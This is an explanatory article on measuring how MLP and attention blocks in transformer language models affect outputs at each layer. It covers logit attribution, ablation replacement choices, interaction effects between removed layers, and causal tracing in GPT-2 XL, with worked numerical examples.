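# How much MLP and attention blocks contribute to a language model's output at each layer

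## What are MLP and attention blocks, and what does it mean for one to have a causal effect?

A language model is a neural network that estimates which piece of text comes next. Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain an attention block and an MLP block. (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network. Many papers call the MLP block the feed-forward block.) The attention block moves information from earlier words to later ones, while the MLP block processes each word separately. To find out how much each kind of block contributes to the output at each layer, researchers usually switch a block off or overwrite its output and see how the prediction changes.

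### From text to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a vector, or list of numbers, called its embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each token position keeps its own vector through the layers, and every block adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks.

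After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit leaves them unchanged.

Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a language model predicts the next token from the vector at the last token, "of". The embedding of "of" contains nothing about Paris, and only attention blocks can bring that information over from earlier positions. Each attention block consists of several parallel heads. A head assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream.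 An MLP block uses only the vector at its own position. It multiplies this vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

### The layer equations

In most models the attention block runs first. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write such a layer as follows, where $h_l$ is the residual stream entering layer $l$ and Norm is a rescaling step:

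$$a_l = \text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

The MLP block's input, $\hat{h}_l$, contains the attention output $a_l$, so removing the attention block also changes what the MLP block in the same layer computes.

Some models run the two blocks in parallel, on the same input:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + \text{Attn}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l)) + \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

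GPT-J, an open model from 2021, has this parallel layout. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) adopted it because it had raised throughput by 15% in an earlier codebase, with comparable loss early in training. *Pythia* (2023), a family of models built for research, uses the same design. In a parallel layer, removing attention doesn't affect the MLP block in that layer, only the blocks in later layers. In a sequential model such as Llama, it also changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, so the same ablation tests something slightly different there than in Pythia.

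The difference may be modest in practice, at least outside the early layers. *CQIL* (2024) reports a test that ran layers 13 to 30 of LLaMA-7B, a sequential model, in parallel. The average score on downstream tasks fell from 65.0 to 63.7, so those MLP blocks evidently keep most of their effect on task scores without the attention output of their own layer. The test left the early layers unchanged.

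### Why the outputs add up, and where the sum breaks

Since every block adds its output to the stream, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_0 + \sum_l (a_l + m_l)$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding the results. So if the unembedding matrix acted directly on this vector, each logit would be exactly the sum of one contribution from the embedding and one from each block.

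The obstacle is a last normalisation step just before the unembedding. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size (and multiplies each entry by a learned constant):

$$\text{RMSNorm}(z) = \frac{z}{\sigma(z)}\,G, \qquad \sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i z_i^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries and $G$ holds the constants. LayerNorm, the older version, also subtracts the average entry first. In both, the divisor depends on all the blocks. Suppose the stream has only two entries, one block contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 7). The sum is (1, 7), the divisor is 5, and the first entry becomes 0.2. Without the second block, the sum is (1, 0), the divisor is about 0.71, and the first entry becomes 1.41. Removing the second block makes the first entry about seven times larger, even though that block contributed nothing to it.

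McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out that the logits are an exact sum of contributions if the normalisation divisor is fixed at its value from the ordinary run. Fixing the divisor is the standard workaround, but it can be inaccurate. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared the fixed-divisor estimate for attention heads in GPT-2 Small with the exact change in the correct next token's logit when a head's output is subtracted just before the final normalisation. Across 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect. They then fine-tuned a copy of the model with a fixed linear scaling in place of every normalisation step, and the error fell to zero.

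A few neurons affect the output almost entirely through the normalisation divisor. Baroni and colleagues examined three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP block of GPT-2 Medium, which have large output weights and push all logits by about the same amount. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so this push should have almost no effect. But replacing each neuron's activation with its average raised the model's prediction error, and this effect disappeared in the copy without normalisation.

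### Total, direct and indirect effect

Removing a block changes the output in two ways. The block's own term drops out of the sum, and later blocks receive a different input, so their outputs change too. McGrath and colleagues separate these two effects using definitions from causal inference.

- The **total effect** is the change in the output when a researcher replaces the block's output and lets all later blocks react.
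- The **direct effect** is the change when the researcher makes the same replacement but holds every other block at its original output.
- The **indirect effect** is the change when the block keeps its original output, while the later blocks take the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

The replacement may be zero, an average or a value from another input, and the choice affects the result. (Causal tracing, a patching method, uses "indirect effect" in a sense of its own.)

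For example, suppose the logit of the correct token is $e + a + m$, where the embedding contributes $e = 1$, the attention block contributes $a = 2$, and the MLP block, which depends on attention, contributes $m = 1 + 0.5a = 2$. The logit is 5. Replacing the attention block's contribution with zero lowers the MLP contribution to 1 and the logit to $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$, so the total effect is 3. If the MLP contribution had stayed at 2, the logit would have been 3, so the direct effect is 2. Keeping $a = 2$ and lowering only $m$ to 1 gives a logit of 4, so the indirect effect is 1.

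Removing the MLP block instead lowers the logit by 2, and all of that effect is direct. The two blocks therefore have equal direct effects, but attention has a larger total effect, 3 compared with 2. The total effects add up to 5, although the two blocks together supplied only 4 of the logit's 5 points, because the point that passes from attention through the MLP block is counted once for each block. Total effects are therefore not shares of the output and need not sum to 100%.

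The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect. If the MLP contribution were $3 - 0.5a$, removing attention would raise it from 2 to 3, so the logit would fall by only 1 even though attention's direct effect is 2.

In these examples, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the logit is a plain sum. They would do so however complicated the MLP block's response to $a$ was. They generally don't add up if the normalisation divisor also changes, or if the researcher measures a probability instead of a logit. Only blocks at the last token can affect the next-token prediction directly. An MLP block acting on an earlier token, such as "Tower", can influence the prediction only through a later attention block that carries the result to the last token.

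### What counts as the output

A drop of 3 in a logit can be a disaster or nothing at all, depending on the other tokens. Besides the target's logit, researchers commonly use these measures:

- the logit difference, which is the target's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer;
- the probability of the target;
- the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability and the quantity that training reduces;
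- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after, $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$;
- task accuracy, the share of prompts on which the right answer comes out on top.

The table takes the removal above, in which the target's logit falls from 5 to 2, and adds a single rival token.

| Measure | Rival stays at 0 | Rival stays at 4 | Rival falls from 4 to 1 |
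|---|---|---|---|
| Target logit | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 | 5 → 2 |
| Logit difference | 5 → 2 | 1 → −2 | 1 → 1 |
| Target probability | 99.3% → 88.1% | 73.1% → 11.9% | 73.1% → 73.1% |
| Loss | 0.01 → 0.13 | 0.31 → 2.13 | 0.31 → 0.31 |
| KL divergence | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0 |
| Answer correct? | yes → yes | yes → no | yes → yes |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When the measures disagree, they trust the logit difference most, because blocks add to the logits. But the logit difference can also mislead in patching experiments. The corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high probability, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

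The choice of metric can change how concentrated an effect appears. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) gave GPT-2 XL factual prompts with the subject swapped, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They then copied MLP outputs back in from the original run, five neighbouring layers at a time. Measured in probability, the summed effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens, which suggests that the effect is concentrated at the last token. Measured in logit difference, the ratio for the same patches was only 1.22.

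Probability also can't fall below zero. In another of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence with the right name, and the corrupted prompt had already lowered that name's probability to 0.03. A component that hurts the answer could lower it by at most another 0.03, and one of two attention heads known to have a harmful effect went undetected.

Accuracy is an even coarser measure, since it changes only when the top answer changes. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that, on one task in each of two open models, OLMoE and OLMo, ablating the components selected for the task shrank the correct answer's lead but left accuracy almost unchanged. Accuracy that stays flat when a block is ablated is therefore only weak evidence that the block does nothing.

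### Reading a block's output through the output matrix

Researchers can estimate a block's direct effect with little compute and no intervention. They treat the block's output as if it were the whole residual stream, dividing it by the final divisor from the ordinary run and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix. The result is the block's contribution to every logit. McGrath and colleagues show that, with the divisor fixed, this equals the direct effect of setting the block to zero. Researchers call this technique the logit lens, especially when they apply it to the whole stream at a middle layer. When they apply it to a single block, they usually call it direct logit attribution.

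*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the logit lens, applied to the whole residual stream, gave no plausible predictions in models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the logit lens seems to work, the same feature may be represented differently at different layers, and the unembedding matrix fits only the last layer's representation.

A single block's contribution is hard to measure because later blocks can change its effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) explains that a later attention head can amplify or cancel what a block wrote. A later MLP block can also turn a vector that favours no particular answer into one that does. A block may also affect the output by changing which tokens a later head attends to. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) argues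 that when a block works mainly through other blocks, the lens picks up only a side-effect.

Direct contribution leaves out a block's effects through later layers, which biases any comparison across depth because early blocks have the most layers above them. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) measured both direct contribution and the effect of removal in one model, using single neurons and attention channels as the units. The later half of the layers had about twice the direct contribution of the earlier half. But removing the 16 top-ranked units had nearly the same effect in both halves, changing 32% of predictions for the later half and 29% for the earlier.

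The gap is wider in *reward-lens* (2026), a study of reward models, which are language models adapted to output a single quality score. In the Skywork model, on pairs of replies that differed in helpfulness, direct attribution ranked the MLP blocks of layers 31, 30 and 29 highest. Patching ranked the MLP blocks of layers 0 and 1 highest, with effects of 30.3 and 11.5 points of reward, and found almost no effect for the late blocks. Direct effects can therefore increase with depth while total effects decrease in the same model.

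### Why size is not enough

The length of a block's output vector relative to the stream it joins can understate the block's causal effect. Csordás and colleagues measured this relative length for Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school maths problems. It held up through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. But when they skipped whole layers and measured the change in output probabilities, the late layers were about as important for the token being predicted as the early ones.

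The length of a block's contribution doesn't measure its direction. In the two-entry example, the contribution (0, 7) is seven times as long as (1, 0), but it adds nothing to a logit that depends only on the first entry. A long contribution can also raise all logits equally or be canceled by a later block, and a short one can cause a large response in later blocks. We can distinguish these cases only by intervening on the block.

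## How is a block removed, and what should replace its output?

To remove a block, which is called ablation, researchers run the model as usual but replace the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. The replacement can be a vector of zeros, but there are other options. For the same block and prompts, one replacement can give an effect several times as large as another.

### A layer-by-layer sweep

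In a sweep, researchers ablate every block in turn under the same conditions:

1. Choose the inputs, either ordinary text or prompts for one task. The results apply only to inputs of that kind.
2. Choose an output measure, such as the loss or the logit difference.
3. Run the intact model and record the measure.
4. Pick one block and the token positions at which to ablate it. Run the model again, overwrite the block's output at those positions, and let all later blocks recompute theirs.
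5. Subtract the intact result from the ablated one and average over the inputs. The average is the block's total effect.
6. Restore the block and repeat steps 4 and 5 for the next one.
7. Plot the averages against layer number, with separate curves for MLP and attention blocks and an error bar on each point.

Overwriting a component's output takes little code. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common method that multiplies each component's output by a gate, which is normally 1. Setting the gate to 0 ablates the component at every token position without changing the model's weights.

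In *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to transform sentences, for example from active to passive. They then zeroed each attention head and each MLP block separately and recorded how far the probability of the correct next token fell.

### Four replacement values

Let $b(x)$ be the block's output on input $x$, and let $M(x, v)$ be the model's prediction on $x$ when the vector $v$ replaces that output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the first three methods in this table with a fourth that it introduces.

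| Method | Replacement $v$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $0$ | What happens if the block adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | $\mathbb{E}_{x'}[b(x')]$ | What happens if the block writes its average output on every input? |
| Resample ablation | $b(x')$, with $x'$ drawn at random | What happens if the block writes what it would have written on another input? |
| Optimal ablation | $\arg\min_v \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathcal{L}(M(x,v), M(x))$ | How well could the rest of the model do without information from the block? |

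In the last row, $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ is the KL divergence between that prediction and the ablated model's. Researchers can't solve for the optimal constant directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. This takes a separate training run for each block, and the constant fits only the kind of input it was trained on.

None of the four replacements depends on the current input, so all four delete everything the block had computed about it. A replacement can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A vector from another prompt may make the later layers respond as if they were processing that prompt. A vector of zeros may be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

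Optimal ablation minimizes spoofing because no other replacement that ignores the input can give a lower average loss. A random replacement's expected loss is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant, which is the one optimal ablation uses. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss the other three methods add beyond that of optimal ablation entirely to spoofing.

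McGrath and colleagues note that mean ablation averages the block's outputs and then runs the model once, while resample ablation runs the model with many different outputs and averages the effects. They prefer resampling because every replacement is a vector the block actually produces. They used 15 alternative prompts for each input, but individual replacements gave very different results.

Researchers can also choose the other prompt to test something specific. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. Copying values from "The Louvre is in" tests which blocks handle the landmark, while copying them from an Italian version tests which blocks handle the language. Zeroing a block would disturb both. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) therefore considers patching and zeroing different operations, and doesn't treat a difference between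 their results as an error in either.

### A block that writes 10 plus or minus 1

Suppose a model must answer "yes" to half of its inputs and "no" to the other half. One block writes 11 on the "yes" inputs and 9 on the "no" inputs. Later layers subtract a fixed 10 to produce the logit difference, which is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The intact model therefore has a logit difference of 1 on the "yes" inputs and −1 on the "no" inputs, so the correct answer always has the higher logit.

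| Replacement | Logit difference, "yes" inputs | Logit difference, "no" inputs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 1 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Zero | −10 | −10 | 5.00 |
| Mean (10) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Resample (9 or 11) | 1 or −1 | 1 or −1 | 0.81 |
| Optimal (10) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Replacing the block's output with its mean removes all information about the answer, so the model gives each option a probability of one half and the loss rises by 0.38. Replacing the output with zero removes the same information, but it also removes a constant that the block added on every input. The later layers still subtract 10, so the model answers "no" to everything with near certainty. The loss rises by 4.69, about twelve times as much, and most of that increase comes from the missing constant.

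*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an attention head's output in the same way, into a reference mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The study still used zero ablation, because practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. It treats a large drop only as evidence that removing the heads completely harms the model.

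The right measure of the block's importance depends on its purpose. An engineer who wants to delete the block to make the model faster needs 4.69, at least if nothing will make up for the missing constant. A researcher needs 0.38 to measure how much information about the input the block passes to the rest of the model.

The mean and the optimal constant are the same in this example because it is symmetrical. More generally, Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the later computation is linear and the error is a squared distance. But the later layers of a real model are not linear. The block in the example never outputs exactly 10, so a later neuron that responded only to values very close to 10 would be inactive in the intact model and active under mean ablation.

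### How much the choice matters in real models

Li and Janson ablated all 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, one at a time, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". The average KL divergence was 0.058 with zero ablation, 0.056 with resampling, 0.041 with the mean and 0.0035 with the optimal constant. For the median component, the optimal constant had 11% of the effect of zero ablation and 33% of the effect of mean ablation. On this task, most of the damage measured with zero or mean ablation therefore came from the replacement value, not from the missing information.

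A depth profile can still be useful if the inflation is similar from layer to layer. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, tested this on small language models trained for the purpose. Most have two stacks, one that stores context and one that predicts the next token. Kim ablated whole layers in one stack at a time, first with zeros and then with average values, and measured the rise in loss per token.

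The two methods ranked the layers similarly. The rank correlation between the two profiles, where 1 means an identical order, lay between 0.86 and 1.00 for every model and stack. The sizes differed much more:

| Model and ablated layer | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Two-tower 12+12, first context layer | 4.59 | 8.33 |
| Sequential 12+12, first context layer | 3.85 | 6.16 |
| SPS, first layer, context side | 3.45 | 0.80 |
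| Sequential 6+6, first prediction layer | 2.05 | 0.86 |

In the first two rows, mean ablation did more damage than zero ablation, the reverse of the worked example. Kim attributes this to the average erasing differences between token positions and also inserting a nonzero vector. Kim concludes that the relative importance of layers is more reliable than the raw amount of damage. The evidence comes from whole layers in unusual models with 6 or 12 layers per stack, so the conclusion may not apply to separate MLP and attention blocks in a large standard model.

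Zero ablation and mean ablation also agree more closely when the average activation is near zero, because they then insert nearly the same value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to each of a set of grammar tests and compared the losses in accuracy under the two methods. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the average activation was close to zero, the correlation between the two methods' losses was at least 0.988. In GPT-2, where averages were often clearly different from zero, it was 0.541.

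Researchers can therefore try both zeros and averages and check whether their conclusion holds. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used zero ablation but repeated its main experiments with averages, since there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), the choice made little difference. Ablating five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, by 40.6% with zeros and by 36.3% with averages.

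### Choosing the token positions

A block produces one output vector per token, so ablating it at every position of a ten-token prompt removes ten vectors at once. Researchers who want to know where the block matters ablate one position at a time and plot the effects on a grid of layers and positions. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, ablating an MLP block at "Tower" tests whether later attention blocks depend on its output there. Ablating it only at the final "of" tests its contribution at the position where the model makes its prediction, but doesn't measure what it contributed at earlier positions.

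Li and Janson begin every prompt with the same padding token. Later tokens can't influence this first position, so every block's output there is identical on all inputs. Attention heads may still read from this position when no other token gives a strong signal. Zeroing a block's output there would remove no information about the input but could disrupt those heads, so Li and Janson don't replace block outputs at that position.

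Averages also need to match the position. Li and Janson compute a separate mean for each position, but their prompts differ in length. Only the longest prompt reaches the last position, so the mean there would be that prompt's own value and would identify the prompt. They therefore compute a single mean over all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

### The change of scale

Ablating a block changes the divisor in every later normalisation step, so later blocks receive all the other contributions scaled differently. The size of this change depends on what replaces the block's output.

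Suppose the stream has two entries. The block from the worked example writes an average of 10 to the first, and other blocks have written 2 to the second. The divisor is about 7.2, so the next block receives 0.28 as its second entry. After zero ablation, the divisor falls to 1.4 and the next block receives 1.41 as its second entry, five times as large. Mean ablation keeps the 10, so the next block still receives 0.28.

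Replacing a block's output with its mean can still change the scale. If a block writes (3, 0) on half of its inputs and (0, 3) on the other half, the mean is (1.5, 1.5), which is about 30% shorter than either. Resampling avoids this because it inserts outputs of ordinary length. Researchers can also freeze the later divisors, as they do with the final one, to separate the change of scale from the rest of the effect.

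### Removing several blocks at once

A sweep removes one block at a time, but the separate effects may not add up to the effect of removing the same blocks together. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two logic gates. In an OR gate, either component can produce the answer, so ablating one does nothing, while ablating both destroys the answer. In an AND gate, the answer needs both components, so ablating either one destroys it, and adding the two effects counts the same damage twice.

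Both patterns occur in real models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied eleven attention heads in GPT-2 Small that supply the right name on prompts like the one about Mary and John. Ablating the heads one at a time lowered the model's lead for the right name by amounts that sum to 0.67. Ablating them together lowered it by 1.30, about half of the original 2.57, because some of the heads act as backups for others. For a random set of eleven heads, the effects were roughly additive.

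Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, made the same comparison for whole layers. They divided models from four families into groups, mostly of two adjacent layers, and scored about 53,000 shortened versions on short passages from Wikipedia. If $c(S)$ is the rise in loss from removing the set $S$, the interaction between groups $i$ and $j$ is

$$c(\{i,j\}) - c(\{i\}) - c(\{j\}).$$

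For most nearby groups, removing two together increased the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. This excess shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. A group is critical if removing it alone more than doubles the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss), and the critical groups are usually the earliest ones. Removing two critical groups together increased the loss by much less than the sum, because the loss can't get much worse once the model has already failed.

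The gap between the effect of removing groups together and the sum of their separate effects grew with the number of groups removed. From two groups to six, it rose from 21% to 50% of the joint effect in Qwen3-1.7B, and from 7% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B. The gap remained when Su and colleagues replaced each removed layer with its mean update, so a missing constant doesn't explain it. It shrank when they replaced each run of removed layers with a linear map fitted to reproduce the run's output. A fitted map disrupts the model less than any constant because it still responds to the input, and it tests how much the model needs the nonlinear part of the layers.

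Ignoring the interactions can lead to a poor choice of what to remove. When Su and colleagues removed the four groups with the smallest separate effects from Gemma-3-4B, perplexity was 581% higher than with the best choice of four. So even if a sweep finds ten layers that are each harmless to remove, removing all ten together may still damage the model.

The same problem affects attempts to measure how much each type of block contributes. Chen and colleagues added up the separate effects of all components in their sweep and attributed 65% of the sum to MLP blocks and 35% to attention. But total effects aren't shares of the output, and the sweep didn't test whether they were additive.

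Removing every block above a chosen layer leaves no later blocks whose outputs could change, and the result is the same as applying the logit lens to the residual stream at that layer. If researchers remove the last block, then the last two, and so on, the successive increases in loss add up to the total increase from removing them all, but each increase depends on the order of removal. If either of two blocks is enough to produce the answer, removing the upper one first doesn't raise the loss, and the whole increase is then attributed to the lower one.

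### Controls and repeated runs

The simplest control overwrites a block's output with the same value. This should have no effect, so any change points to a coding error or rounding. In Kim's experiments, such controls changed the loss by at most 0.0001 per token.

Another control ablates the same number of randomly chosen components of the same kind, to check whether the effect is specific to the selected ones. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization*, ablating five random heads lowered the GSM8K result by about 6%, compared with 40.6% for the selected heads. The difference was much smaller in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, where mean ablation lowered accuracy by 7.88% for the selected units and by 5.82% for random ones.

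Random components should come from the same layers as the ones under study, because removing early components can do unusually large damage. Kim ablated three chosen heads in one model and compared them with 100 random draws of three heads with similar attention statistics. The random heads did at least as much damage in 65 of the draws, but in none once Kim excluded heads in the first layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) avoids this problem by using control sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the set it tests. Each layer has only one MLP block, so researchers can only compare a whole block with those at other depths or replace its output with a random vector of the same length.

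Researchers sometimes remove only one direction of an internal vector $h$, replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot w)w$, where $w$ has length 1. They usually find $w$ with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the vector. Removing a random direction is the natural control, but it doesn't show whether the property is gone. Jiang (2026, *Refit the Probe*) trained a new probe after each such removal, and the new probe recovered essentially the original accuracy in every case checked.

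Jiang then removed directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions were removed. Similarly, ablating a whole block may not remove the information it wrote, since other blocks may have written the same information into the residual stream.

Error bars usually show variation across prompts, but the result can also depend on the random seed that set the model's initial weights. Kim trained two copies of each main model. Zeroing the top context layer of the Sequential 12+12 design raised the loss by 2.26 in one copy and by 0.56 in the other. Kim counts the size of an effect as replicated only if it has the same sign in both copies and differs between them by a factor of at most 1.5. The effect of removing the first layer met this criterion.

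## How does causal tracing separate the effects of MLP and attention blocks?

Unlike ablation, which disrupts part of a normal run, causal tracing restores part of a corrupted one. Researchers add noise to the subject of a factual prompt so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. They then copy one internal value back from a normal run and measure how much the probability of the correct answer recovers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and used it to compare MLP and attention blocks in GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters).

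### Three runs of one prompt

One example prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of", with the answer "Seattle". The model splits the subject into four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le".

1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt as usual, and the researchers save the residual stream at every token and layer, along with every block's output.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the four subject tokens and run the model again. The words "is in the city of" keep their ordinary embeddings, so the model can still tell that the prompt asks for a city, but not which building it is about.
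3. **Restored run.** They repeat the corrupted run with the same noise. At one token and one layer, they overwrite the residual stream with the vector saved from the clean run. All later blocks then compute their outputs as usual.

The noise comes from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is three times that of the token embeddings. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues traced this prompt in GPT-J, and the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.

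Meng and colleagues define two quantities:

$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $P[o]$ is the probability of the answer $o$ in the clean run, and $P_*[o]$ is its probability in the corrupted run. The remaining term is its probability in the corrupted run after the researchers restore the clean value of $h_i^{(l)}$, the residual stream at token $i$ and layer $l$. The names make sense if the noise is the cause under study. The total effect is then how much the noise lowers the answer's probability, and the indirect effect is how much of that drop is reversed by restoring one clean state. But the restored state can change the output of every later block. This makes the "indirect effect" the total effect of the patch under the definitions used for ablation, so "restoration effect" is a less confusing name.

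Some results in this grid of tokens and layers are predictable before running the experiment. The noise doesn't touch the embedding of "of", so restoring it changes nothing. Restoring the last layer's state at "of" fully recovers the answer, because the model computes its prediction from that state. The trace is useful because it shows where, between these two extremes, restoring a single clean state starts to affect the prediction.

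### The GPT-2 XL experiment

Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, using ten noise samples per prompt. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. They report this drop, the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored single hidden states, MLP outputs and attention outputs in turn.

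| What they restored | Token | Layer at the peak | Gain in points | Share of the 18.6 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual-stream state | last subject token | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | last subject token | 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | last subject token | not given | 1.6 | 9% |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | last token of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

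The first row is uncertain because the main text and an appendix imply different gains. The main text gives 8.7 percentage points, but the appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% after the best single-state restoration, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points.

At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs helped about four times as much as restoring attention outputs. This doesn't rank MLP blocks above attention blocks overall, because the largest gain from either kind of block came from attention, later in the network and at the last token of the prompt, where the model has to collect the answer from earlier positions. The results suggest that MLP blocks process the subject in the middle layers and attention blocks move the result to the end of the prompt in higher layers. Meng and colleagues also propose that the middle MLP blocks store the facts, but that claim needs separate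 evidence.

Restoring the state in the first row doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of block, because a clean state at layer 15 includes the outputs of every MLP and attention block up to that layer. A peak there means that the accumulated sum is most useful at that depth. It doesn't show that layer 15 contributed most to that sum. Meng and colleagues therefore also restored the outputs of each kind of block separately.

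The averages also obscure differences between facts. When Meng and colleagues chose the best group of MLP outputs for each prompt, the probability rose to 23.6% on average, most of the way back to 27.0%, compared with a peak of only 15.0% on the average curve. Such a gap arises whenever facts peak in different places. Suppose restoring layer 10 adds 10 points for one fact, restoring layer 20 adds 10 points for another, and restoring any other layer has no effect. Each fact then has a peak of 10 points, but the average curve never rises above 5. Picking the highest of many noisy values also inflates the 23.6% figure somewhat. Hase and colleagues found the same spread in GPT-J, where many of 652 facts had their peaks in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, far from the peak of the average.

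The decisive token also varies. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the state at "Mitsubishi" strongly affected where GPT-2 XL placed the company's headquarters, while the state at "Electric" had little effect. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive word was "Windows".

### Why ten layers at a time?

Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention block had almost no effect, because each output is a small term in a long sum and the rest of the sum stays corrupted. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten layers together, from $l-4$ to $l+5$, and plotted the result at layer $l$. This makes the effect visible but makes it harder to tell which layers produce it.

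Suppose that only the MLP block in layer 20 matters, and that restoring it adds 6 points. The window for layer $l$ runs from layer $l-4$ to layer $l+5$, so it includes layer 20 for every $l$ from 15 to 24. This one block therefore raises the curve by 6 points at ten consecutive layers. Now suppose instead that only the MLP blocks in layers 16 and 24 matter, and that each adds 3 points.

| Plotted layer | Only layer 20 matters | Layers 16 and 24 matter |
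|---|---|---|
| 10 and below | 0 | 0 |
| 11–14 | 0 | 3 |
| 15–18 | 6 | 3 |
| 19–20 | 6 | 6 |
| 21–24 | 6 | 3 |
| 25–28 | 0 | 3 |
| 29 and above | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the curve peaks at layers 19 and 20, which have no effect. So the MLP peak that Meng and colleagues plot at layer 17 reflects the combined effect of layers 13 to 22, and the attention peak at layer 32 reflects the combined effect of layers 28 to 37. This kind of curve can't isolate a peak in the effect of a single layer.

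Windows also distort the two ends of the curve. The window shrinks to six layers at layer 0, because there are no earlier layers to include, and to five at layer 47. This alone would make effects near the ends look smaller. A ten-layer window also blurs the results more in a shallower model, since it covers 36% of the depth of GPT-J, which has 28 layers, but only 21% of the depth of GPT-2 XL.

A window's effect also differs from the sum of its layers' separate effects. Zhang and Nanda restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, added up the gains of neighbouring layers, and compared the sum with the gain from restoring the same layers together. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured probability, the peak gain from restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed gains for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer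 gains had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

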